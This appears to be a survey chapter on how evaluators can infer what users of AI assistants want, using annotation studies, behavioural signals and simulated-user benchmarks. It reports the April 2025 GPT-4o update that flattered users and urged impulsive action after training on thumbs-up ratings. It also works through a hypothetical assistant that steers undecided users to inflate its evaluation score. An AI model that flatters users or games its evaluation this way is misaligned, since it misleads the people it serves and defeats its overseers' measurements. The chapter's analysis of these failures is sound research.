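### What disagreement can mean

Suppose three annotators read the traveller's first message. One labels the destination "beach", another "city break" and the third "open". There are several possible reasons for this:

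- **Careless annotators.** Somebody was in a hurry, or misunderstood the instructions.
- **An ambiguous text.** The traveller knew where she wanted to go, but her words fit many destinations.
- **A goal with no settled answer.** The traveller had not decided, so "beach" and "city break" are guesses about a choice she had yet to make.

Carelessness is the easiest problem to fix. Training the annotators, paying them more or taking a majority vote should reduce the errors. If the text is ambiguous, a vote only finds the most popular guess, but the traveller could still say which destination she meant. If she hadn't decided on one, neither she nor the annotators can supply it.

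One way to detect carelessness is to show an annotator the same item twice. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson used existing data to do this in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*. Paid assessors had judged which documents were relevant to a topic, and the collections happened to contain near-duplicates. Assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 24% of the duplicate pairs in which they had judged at least one document relevant.

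Assessors contradicted themselves more often when the duplicates were far apart in the pile. In one collection, they had read an average of 133 other documents between duplicates they judged differently, compared with 32 between duplicates they judged the same. Scholer and colleagues suggest that assessors forgot their criteria or changed them. The practitioners who graded model outputs in the EvalGen study did something similar. Scholer's assessors also tended to repeat their previous judgment.

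This is a fair test because the document was essentially the same both times. An evaluator can test an annotator's labels for turn 1 the same way, since the traveller's first message and the state of her goal at that turn can't change afterwards. The test doesn't work on her own answers at turns 1 and 6, because she may have made up her mind in between.

If each of the three annotators repeats their own label a week later, carelessness is unlikely to explain their disagreement. But the evaluator still can't tell whether the message was ambiguous or the user hadn't settled on a goal. Hiring more outside annotators won't help, because they will all be reading the same message.

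### Disagreement among experts

Even careful, well-qualified people disagree about which response serves a request better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports written by AI systems. For each of 5,651 questions, at least three of them read two reports and chose the better one.

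Any two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, when tossing coins would have given 50%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.428. Agreement varied by topic:

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 |
| Science and technology | 0.476 |
| Daily life | 0.371 |
| Arts | 0.348 |

Carelessness probably explains little of this. The experts had to pass a practice round, read both reports in full, and explain each choice in a sentence or two. The researchers checked them throughout using pairs with predetermined answers, and had any pair redone if an expert finished it in under three minutes. The comparisons were hard by design, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question and didn't allow ties.

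Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to how verifiable the topics are. Two lawyers can look up whether a report describes a regulation correctly, but not whether a restaurant guide should put price before atmosphere. A holiday in May would come under daily life, near the bottom of the table. The differences are not huge, though. Assuming chance agreement is about 50% for every topic, the experts agreed on roughly 75% of the pairs about law and 67% of those about the arts.

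When their criteria conflicted, the experts were supposed to put the reader's information need first, but no real reader had asked the questions. Software generated them from a network of linked topics, and GPT-5 reworded them to sound more like real users' questions. When two experts disagreed about what a question called for, there was no user to ask. The labels record what experts think a typical reader would need, which is useful for training a writing system but can't show how well experts read a particular user's intent.

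### Stable rankings

Defenders of outside annotators can reasonably reply that an evaluator often only needs to know which of two assistants is better, and poor labels may be good enough for that. Search researchers have tested this idea since the 1960s, with encouraging results.

Information retrieval researchers evaluate search systems with test collections, which consist of a fixed set of documents, a list of search topics, and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Every system is scored on the same judgments. To see how much the choice of assessor matters, researchers have other people judge the documents again and check whether the systems rank in the same order.

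Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared different assessors' judgments for collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. The assessors differed substantially, but the rankings of the systems were very similar. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the comparison with modern search systems and a collection from 2019. They list the results of earlier studies alongside their own. Overlap here is the number of documents that both assessors judged relevant, divided by the number that at least one assessor judged relevant.

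| Study | Overlap between assessors | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 0.30 | not reported |
| Burgin | 0.49 | not reported |
| Voorhees | 0.36 | 0.890 |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.897 |

The correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A tau of 0.9 means that about 95% of pairs of systems come out in the same order. So even when assessors agreed on only about one in seven of the documents that either considered relevant, they almost always agreed on which of two systems was better.

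Annotators who often misjudge individual conversations can still rank two assistants correctly. Suppose assistant A serves its users' goals in 70 out of 100 conversations and assistant B in 60, and annotators misjudge 30% of each assistant's successes and 30% of its failures. They recognise 49 of A's 70 successes and mistake 9 of its 30 failures for successes, so A scores 58. They recognise 42 of B's 60 successes and mistake 12 of its 40 failures for successes, so B scores 54.

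A still correctly ranks above B, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, so the evaluator needs more conversations to be sure of the order. The order stays correct at any error rate below 50%, provided that the rate is the same for both assistants. The scores themselves are wrong, so an evaluator could use these labels to claim that A is better than B but not that A succeeds 58% of the time.

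### When the rescue fails

The rankings are reliable only if the annotators' errors don't depend on which system they are judging. TREC's organisers try to ensure this by writing down the search topics before any system runs, pooling the documents that different systems found, and sorting them by identification number, so that assessors can't tell which system found a document or how highly that system ranked it.

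Even then, errors can favour certain systems. Parry and colleagues found that some models ranked lower under the new judgments, often closed-source language models and systems that had learned from them. They suspect that some systems had adapted to the original assessors' opinions over years of development on the same collection. The best systems also scored between 0.78 and 0.80 on the collection's usual scale, close to the 0.81 that the researchers consider a reasonable upper limit given how much people disagree. The judgments may therefore no longer distinguish the best systems from each other, though they can still tell good systems from poor ones.

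Other evidence comes from comparing outsiders with the people who had the original need. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues found low agreement between the people who wrote the search topics, subject experts who hadn't written them, and assessors who were neither. According to *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments* (2018), this disagreement had a small but consistent effect on scores and rankings. The outsiders judged 50 topics and the topic writers only 33, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

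In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Google researchers Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to pick queries from their own search history. The owner of each query and five randomly chosen colleagues then compared two sets of results for it, without being told whose query it was. In five experiments, the researchers had made one set worse on average, for example by moving good results further down the page. Owners and colleagues both preferred the better set in all five, but owners preferred it more strongly. The difference was significant in two of the experiments with swapped or altered results and in one that compared results from further down Google's list.

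Outside annotators would have reached the right verdict in all five of these experiments, which supports their defenders. But the sixth experiment tested a real change that Google was considering. Outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral, as were the measurements from people using the live search engine. This is a single case, and Google didn't reveal what the change was. Still, it was the only one of the six experiments in which the company didn't already know the answer, and relying on outsiders would have misled it.

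Unlike in search tests, an assistant can gain by steering its users, as it can with surveys after the task. Suppose B pushes undecided users towards the coast, while A shows them contrasting plans. Annotators who read B's transcripts to the end conclude that its users wanted the sea from the start. They now recognise 54 of B's 60 successes and mistake 20 of its 40 failures for successes. B therefore scores 74 while A still scores 58, although A served its users better.

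Hiding the rest of the transcript from annotators helps when they label the user's first turn. If they see only "a short trip in May, 600 euros", their label can't depend on what either assistant did next, and both assistants are judged against the same label. The label may still be unfair. An annotator who assumes that everyone wants the beach will favour an assistant that makes the same assumption, and the risk is greater if the annotator is a language model closely related to one of the assistants.

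By turn 3, the evaluator can't hide the assistant's influence. Assistant A's user has seen a hiking plan and a museum plan, and assistant B's user has seen three villages by the sea. Annotators have to read those replies to understand what "the second one, please" refers to. Even if the two users started with the same open goal, they may now want different things, so there is no longer a single label for scoring both assistants.

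## Can intent be inferred from what users do?

An evaluator can also observe what the traveller does instead of asking her what she wants. She might open one plan and ignore another, reword her request, cut a day from the itinerary or close the window. Companies that run assistants can record such actions in every conversation without prompting the user to decide anything. But someone still has to infer the goal behind each action.

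### Working backwards from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand, or be moving erratically towards the same place as before.

Baker and colleagues treat this kind of guess as planning in reverse. People tend to take efficient steps towards their goals, so an observer can ask how likely the steps would be under each possible goal. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a probability for each goal:

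P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, called the prior, is how probable the goal was before the observer saw any actions. The sign ∝ means the observer still has to scale the results so they add up to 1.

To test this, the researchers showed 16 people a dot moving through a maze and told them it was an alien heading for one of three marked places. The animation paused along the way, and people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a shortcut to place B. When the alien walked around the wall instead of using the gap, people thought it was probably not going to B. When it then turned towards B after all, they quickly changed their judgment.

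In the simplest model of these ratings, the alien has one goal from start to finish, and any detour counts as noise. In another, the alien may switch goals after any step. The changing-goal model correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the fixed-goal model.

The gap was wider in a second experiment, in which people saw a whole path and then rated which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The changing-goal model reached 0.95. The fixed-goal model reached only 0.57, because it has to give the same answer for every point on the path. An evaluator who labels all six turns of the May trip "quiet village" also assumes that the goal never changed.

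These figures show how well the models match observers' judgments, and observers can be wrong, as the outside annotators often were. Even the changing-goal model can't represent an alien that hasn't made up its mind, because it assumes the alien has exactly one of the three goals at every step. If the model gives A and B 50% each, it means the observer is unsure which goal the alien has.

### One click on the hiking page

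Suppose the two plans at turn 3 are links, and the traveller opens the hiking page. An evaluator who considers only settled goals might start with a prior of 0.4 for hiking, 0.4 for museums and 0.2 for rest. Someone who wants to hike opens that page first with probability 0.6, and someone with either of the other goals does so with probability 0.2. For hiking, the calculation is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 67%.

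A second evaluator assigns a prior of 0.5 to "undecided and browsing" and halves the priors on the other three. An undecided user opens the hiking page first with probability 0.35.

| Goal | Probability of the click | Prior, settled goals only | After the click | Prior, with "undecided" | After the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 0.6 | 40% | 67% | 20% | 34% |
| Museums | 0.2 | 40% | 22% | 20% | 11% |
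| Rest | 0.2 | 20% | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| Undecided | 0.35 | – | – | 50% | 49% |

The first evaluator would label turn 3 "hiking" with some confidence, while the second would consider "undecided" the best guess. Both saw the same click, and their labels differ only because the second evaluator's model allows for an unformed goal.

The click is still useful, because both evaluators now think hiking is three times as likely as museums. But it only lowered the probability that she is undecided from 50% to 49%. Users with a settled goal open the hiking page with an average probability of 36%, almost the same as undecided users.

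More clicks can help. Suppose she opens the museum page next, and the probability of this is 0.6 for someone who wants museums or is undecided and comparing the plans, and 0.2 for someone who wants hiking or rest. The probability that she is undecided then rises to 67%. However, if the model allows goals to change, the same two clicks could also be explained by a switch from hiking to museums. The probability of each explanation depends on how often users change their minds and how often they start without a goal, which the evaluator would have to estimate from other evidence, for instance by asking a sample of users.

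### Different explanations for the same choices

Researchers who study decisions have a similar problem, since different ways of thinking can lead to the same choice. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether think-aloud records help, using data from 72 people who had each made 19 choices between risky options while thinking aloud.

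A language model wrote small programs meant to reproduce each person's choices. The researchers kept the program that best predicted ten choices withheld from the model. They did this once with the choices alone and once with the think-aloud records added.

Adding the think-aloud records changed the type of the winning program for 69.4% of participants. For example, the winner might change from a program that compared the values of the two options directly to one that first combined the gains, losses and odds within each option. On average, the programs found with the records also predicted the unseen choices better, but they did so for only 59.7% of participants.

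Some of the 69.4% may be due to chance rather than the records, because the search for a program has a random element. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the type would change between two searches on the choices alone. The problem they describe is still real, and it is probably worse for the traveller, because she makes only a handful of choices in a whole conversation and the evaluator needs to know whether she had a goal at all.

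### Follow-up messages

The richest signal in most conversations is the user's next message. A complaint or a thank-you presumably shows whether the reply was good, but most messages contain neither. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models. About 82% contained no explicit feedback on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

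Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found much more feedback in the same collection. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-up messages. Their sample is small, but their definition is also broader, counting rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. Two of them agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on how fine the categories were. So researchers can label feedback reliably under one definition and still get a very different total from those who use another.

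The broader definition creates a problem when goals are still forming. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback that the first response fell short. The user may well have expected labelled axes from the start, but may also have realised only on seeing the plot that readers would need a label. Rephrasing is somewhat better evidence of a bad reply, because the user seems to be asking for the same thing again, though people often add a requirement as they reword. If the traveller changes "a short trip in May" to "a relaxing trip in May", she may be correcting the assistant or making up her mind.

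Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much a follow-up can change the standard for judging a reply. They took requests whose first reply had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies, one based on the original request alone and one that also took the feedback into account. A reward model then scored both. The reply written with the feedback scored higher 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 48% of the time when it was also given the feedback.

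A reply that suits the second message can therefore score lower as an answer to the first, at least with this reward model. An evaluator who scores the first reply against the second message is judging it by a standard that the assistant could not have inferred from the original request.

Training on such replies, rather than on new replies to the same requests, improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are more fully specified, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

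Even clear feedback can be a bad label. Liu and colleagues found some users praising models for complying with attempts to get around their safety rules, and Peng and colleagues found some complaining about correct refusals. Peng's team corrected about 572 such complaints in a training set of 186,000 examples. Their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of the relevant tests with the correction and only 28.5% without it. These users knew what they wanted, so their feedback probably recorded their intent accurately, but it was a poor guide to whether the reply was good.

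### A bad answer or a changed mind?

Developers often push back on coding agents, which edit files and run commands on request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In these sessions, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts.

A language model classified the messages, and its instructions counted both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as corrections. The first reports a mistake and the second changes the request, so the result doesn't mean that half of the agent's work was bad. Human annotators agreed well on the categories (kappa 0.83), but their agreement doesn't show how many corrections were of each kind. The language model was also less accurate than the annotators, and matched their final labels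 on 79% of messages when it only had to classify each message as pushback or not.

Baumann and colleagues also sorted whole sessions by the user's behaviour. "Mind changers", who redirect the overall goal partway through, accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and keeps correcting how the agent carries it out. This suggests that most pushback comes from people who know what they want to build.

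But a user can have a stable overall goal and still be undecided about parts of it. If a developer wants a login page throughout and decides on its layout by rejecting three versions, they would look like a nitpicker. The traveller's overall goal was also stable, since they always wanted a trip in May.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to identify the cause of each breakdown. They analysed 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or resisted the agent. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In one, a developer asked "could we paginate?", and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

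Tang and colleagues attribute that episode to an underspecified instruction, as they do 44.10% of cases of misread intent. The developer may have had page buttons in mind and not mentioned them, or may have thought about navigation only after trying to use the page. Their seven causes do not include a change of mind, although they note that developers often change direction when they see what the agent produces. In 26.85% of all episodes, the cause was labelled as impossible to determine. Two researchers who labelled a sample of episodes agreed on the cause 65% of the time, their lowest agreement on any question.

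The rate of pushback can't settle the matter either. Suppose an assistant sends 100 replies. Thirty miss what the user wanted at the time, and users push back on 24 of those. The other 70 are good, but 21 of them give users new ideas that lead them to revise their requests. A second assistant also sends 100 replies, but 50 miss. Users push back on 40 of those, and only 5 of the good replies lead to revisions based on new ideas. Both assistants have 45 replies that users follow with pushback or a revised request.

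One assistant fails 30 times and the other 50, but both get 45 pushbacks, about the rate in SWE-chat. The better assistant may even get more pushback than the worse one if it shows people options they hadn't considered.

The evidence is much clearer when the user has already stated the requirement. The most common problem Tang and colleagues found, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. If the traveller replies "I said 600 euros" to a 900-euro plan, we can confirm from her first message that the plan was wrong.

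For requirements the user had not stated, an evaluator can again randomise, by giving half the travellers a hiking plan first and the other half a museum plan. If 30% of each group then ask for the coast, which plan they saw probably had little effect on that request. If 40% of those who saw the hiking plan ask for it and 20% of those who saw the museum plan do, the plan influenced what they asked for. As before, this works only for groups of users.

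### Edits and leaving

When users edit a result, they show which parts they don't want. In SWE-chat, developers committed 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote, meaning they saved them to the project's history. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form.

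A deletion is good evidence of what a user wants at that moment. If the traveller crosses out the mountain walk on day two, an evaluator can record "no mountain walk" for that turn, though the traveller may have liked the idea an hour earlier. Keeping something is weaker evidence, because people also keep what they haven't checked. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the agents' code was better in those sessions or the developers checked it less closely.

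Many edits also go unrecorded. Tang and colleagues left out cases where a developer silently fixed the code, since a chat log doesn't show them. The traveller might paste the itinerary into an email to a friend and change half of it there. She might also be unhappy and say nothing, like many ThoughtTrace users.

Leaving is even harder to interpret. If the traveller closes the window after seeing the itinerary, she may have booked the trip, given up or gone to make dinner. Tang and colleagues discarded nearly half of their suspected breakdowns after a second check. About 13% of those came from sessions that ended before the agent could finish, which doesn't prove that anything was wrong. Even among the breakdowns they kept, the conversation rarely showed whether the problem was solved.

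People who leave early can also be missing from the data. SWE-chat receives a log only if the developer commits something, so it often misses sessions that produced nothing useful. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

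### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is deliberate, so it looks like cleaner evidence of intent than an edit or an early exit. But in April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on these ratings.

The update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, reached users on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

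OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it explained that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and thought several changes may have contributed, including changes to how the model used memory and newer data. The case therefore doesn't prove that the clicks alone were responsible.

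OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. It tried the new model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive user signals. It later said this was the wrong call.

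The users may have clicked sincerely, since people often enjoy being agreed with. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers were also most satisfied with a chatbot that sold them the wrong products.

OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction gets heavy weight. That should help with replies that people enjoy and later regret, but an assistant's agreement is a particular risk while the user's goal is still forming. Suppose the traveller writes "maybe hiking?" and the assistant replies that hiking is perfect for her. She may well click thumbs-up. If the assistant had asked whether she minds early starts, or shown her a village as well, she might not have clicked anything. An assistant trained on those clicks would learn to treat a tentative suggestion like hers as a decision.

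## How do benchmarks represent users whose goals change?

The methods so far start with a real conversation and estimate what the person wanted. Benchmark builders usually write the goal first, then have a language model play a user who has that goal, called a simulated user. Nobody has to guess the label, because it is the goal the builder wrote.

These labels are exactly right for the invented user. How much we can learn from them about someone like the traveller depends on how the invented user's goal forms and changes.

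### Goals that are hidden but complete

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that can look up and change orders or flight bookings. In one task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent has to find out all of this by talking to her.

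When the conversation ends, software compares the shop's database with a reference version in which the only change is the return of the water bottle. It also checks that the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64, the amounts she could save with each option. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

This design uses a single final state of the database as ground truth, so each task's instructions must lead to only one outcome. If the instructions didn't say how a customer wanted to pay, the simulated user might answer differently in different runs, and the final databases would differ too. Yao and colleagues therefore tried out each task and rewrote its instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained, which means an undecided customer would have counted as a mistake in the instructions.

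Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) also kept the goal fixed in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, but had the user disclose it in pieces. One of their source problems asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn, while the correct answer remains five hours.

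Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six kinds of task. When a request arrived in pieces over several messages, the models lost 39% of their score on average. They kept about 95% of their score when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The models tended to guess the missing details early and then rely on their guesses. Laban and colleagues call their simulation idealised and present it as a way to study the behaviour of models, not users.

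In this design, the conversation also ends as soon as the assistant gives the right answer, even if the user has more facts to reveal. An assistant that guessed "a quiet village on the coast" at turn 1 would pass, because the village was the right answer before the traveller mentioned it.

Some benchmarks give the user a less definite goal. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) compares twelve benchmarks and marks six as having clear goals and six as lacking them. The unclear goals may still be fully formed, because a benchmark's builder can write out a complete goal and have the simulated user express it vaguely.

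Other benchmarks let the user's goal change. Each of the 315 banking, retail and airline tasks in *AgentChangeBench* (2025) has an ordered list of goals. The benchmark scores whether an agent succeeds and how well it recovers after the goal changes. The ground truth is then a sequence of goals, all of which the builder chose before the conversation started.

### Writing a conversation backwards

Tack and colleagues wanted to represent changing goals without having to write a new reference answer for each one. They took existing tasks with known answers, made each task the last turn of a conversation, and had a language model invent earlier turns that could have led to it.

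One source task asks for the name of an ancient village. The village belongs to a National Historic Landmark that dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet, and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. There are three ways to build a history for this request:

- **Reveal.** The user leaves out a detail, such as the length of the trail, and supplies it later.
- **Revision.** The user first gives a wrong value, such as A.D. 1400, and later corrects it to A.D. 1350.
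- **Switch.** The user first asks a related question, such as how long the trail is, and then moves on to the name of the village.

In the paper's notation, the user's intent at turn t is

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ),

where f is the function, C the details with their values, Cʳᵉᵛ the revealed details, and y the correct answer. At the last turn, all four come from the original task and every detail is out in the open. The original benchmark's own checker can therefore score the final answer. Nothing the assistant says before then counts.

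In the earlier turns, a revision must swap one value for another of the same kind, so a user can't revise by becoming more specific. The user can switch only after revealing every detail of the current task. The user's messages mostly come from templates, so they don't depend on the assistant's replies. In the search tasks, a language model rewrites the messages to sound more natural but must preserve their content.

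In the main experiment, each of the three kinds of change happened twice, for a total of six changes over seven turns. The tasks came from GSM8K (school maths problems), BIRD-SQL (questions to turn into database queries), BrowseComp+ (hard search questions), and SWE-Bench Verified (real software issues). The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, first with the whole task in one message and then after the six changes.

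| | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
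| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Every model lost between 16 and 22 points on GSM8K, whose problems are easy for all of them. On other tasks, some models lost little or nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost three database questions out of 100 and one software task out of 50, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved as many software tasks as before.

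The three zeros are a different kind of failure. Agents could make up to 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test. Several agents, including GPT 5.1, reached that limit after spending nearly all their calls searching the code. Tack and colleagues raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit it more easily, so DeepSeek's unchanged 76% isn't directly comparable with GPT 5.1's zero.

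### Which changes cause the drop

A further experiment tested the kinds of change separately. On GSM8K, GPT 5.5 scored as follows:

| Changes in the conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, whole task in one message | 99.0% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% |
| Two switches | 87.5% |
| Two of each | 80.5% |

Of the three, a revision is the closest to a user changing her mind about what she asked for, and two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's score by only two points. On the software tasks, its score rose with revisions from 86% to 90%, a difference of only two tasks. Most of the loss on GSM8K came from conversations in which the user had first asked a different question. The fall from 99.0% to 80.5% therefore reflects how the model carries information from one task to the next more than how it copes with a change of mind.

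Additional changes, rather than longer conversations, seem to lower accuracy. GPT 5.1 got 87.0% right in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It got 87.5% with three extra turns that only repeated earlier ones, but 82.0% when the three extra turns contained new changes.

Some of the loss also remains when the model is told exactly what the user wants. In one test on the database questions, each message ended with a correct summary of the user's current goal and conditions. This raised GPT 5.5's score after switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when the whole task came in one message. Earlier material in the conversation seems to lower performance even when the current message states the goal correctly.

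The gap may have narrowed in models released since these tests. Training can also reduce it. After fewer than 50 training steps on conversations of this kind, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64% to 76% on a version of GSM8K with changing goals, and it did no worse on the original problems.

The design measures how well a model keeps up with a specification that changes on a schedule and ends at a point fixed in advance. This skill is useful, but the user in this test always has a complete goal, even if she later replaces it, so she is never undecided.

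### A tree of undiscovered intents

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that can't say what it wants until the assistant has helped it find out. They used this simulated user to train and test models.

Creating such a user starts with a finished artefact, like a poem about a tabby cat. A language model lists the requirements that the poem meets, then makes them vaguer step by step, so that "a tabby cat" becomes "a cat", then "a pet", then "an animal". It arranges the resulting intents in trees, with the vaguest at the root and the most specific at the tips. On average, an artefact produces about 27 intents in five or six trees.

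At the start, the user has discovered only some of the roots and asks for, say, a poem with an animal in it. Her set of discovered intents then grows by this rule:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {I′ ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, I′) = 1}

Here Iₜ is the set of branches the user has discovered by turn t, and R(Iₜ) contains the undiscovered branches directly below them. The function φ equals 1 if the assistant's reply rₜ shows something that fits the branch I′ or asks about it. If a draft features a dog, a user who knew only that she wanted an animal may realise that she wants a pet, and can then ask for one. An open question such as "what type of pet?" doesn't help, because she can't answer it yet.

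A near miss, such as showing a dog to a user who has yet to discover that she wants a cat, may bring her closer to realising it. Each near miss adds 0.25 to a running total, and when the total passes a random threshold, the intent moves up one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. A user with an emerging intent can only hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal.

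The main measure is the discovery score, which compares how many intents each model helped the user discover:

(found with this model − found with every model) / (found with at least one model − found with every model)

Suppose the user discovers 14 different intents across the models being compared, 4 of them with every model and 9 with the model being scored. That model's score is (9 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 50%. The score depends on which other models are in the comparison, so adding a better one can lower the other models' scores.

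A second measure checks the assistant's final version against the most specific intents on the tree. Both measures use the poem that existed before the conversation began as ground truth, so a different poem that the user would have liked just as much can get a lower score.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models with this simulator. The table compares the best trained version of each with the best alternative they tested, by discovery score.

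| | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, best alternative | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, best alternative | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.9 |

Training helped in five of the six cases. When the researchers only instructed Llama to help users discover what they wanted, it mostly asked clarifying questions, and its score on drawing fell from 45.6 to 40.0. This fits the argument that asking questions can't reveal a goal that doesn't exist yet. But the evidence is weak, because the simulator's rules prevent the user from answering open questions.

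The researchers also tested the Llama versions on ten travel plans. The original model scored 57.8, and two versions trained only on creative writing scored 63.2 and 54.7. Language models had written all ten plans, so the simulated travellers were supposedly discovering preferences that a model had already written into an itinerary.

The advantage of training persisted when other language models simulated the user, so it doesn't depend on how one model plays the role. But all of these simulated users had the same kind of intent tree.

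### The two assumptions behind the tree

Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that users discover their intents rather than construct them, so the assistant can only bring up possibilities that the user was already disposed towards. They also assume that users never backtrack, so an intent stays discovered once the user has found it. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future work.

They also ran a study in which 75 people each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with an assistant. They randomly assigned each person to use the original Qwen3-8B, the same model with instructions to help them explore, or a trained version. Participants chose a topic from a list, but nobody told them what their text should be like, so many of them probably started with an unformed goal.

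With the trained version, 84% of participants rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the three groups were the same size, each had 25 people, and the gap between 84% and 80% would be one person. People who used the trained version were also more satisfied with what they had written.

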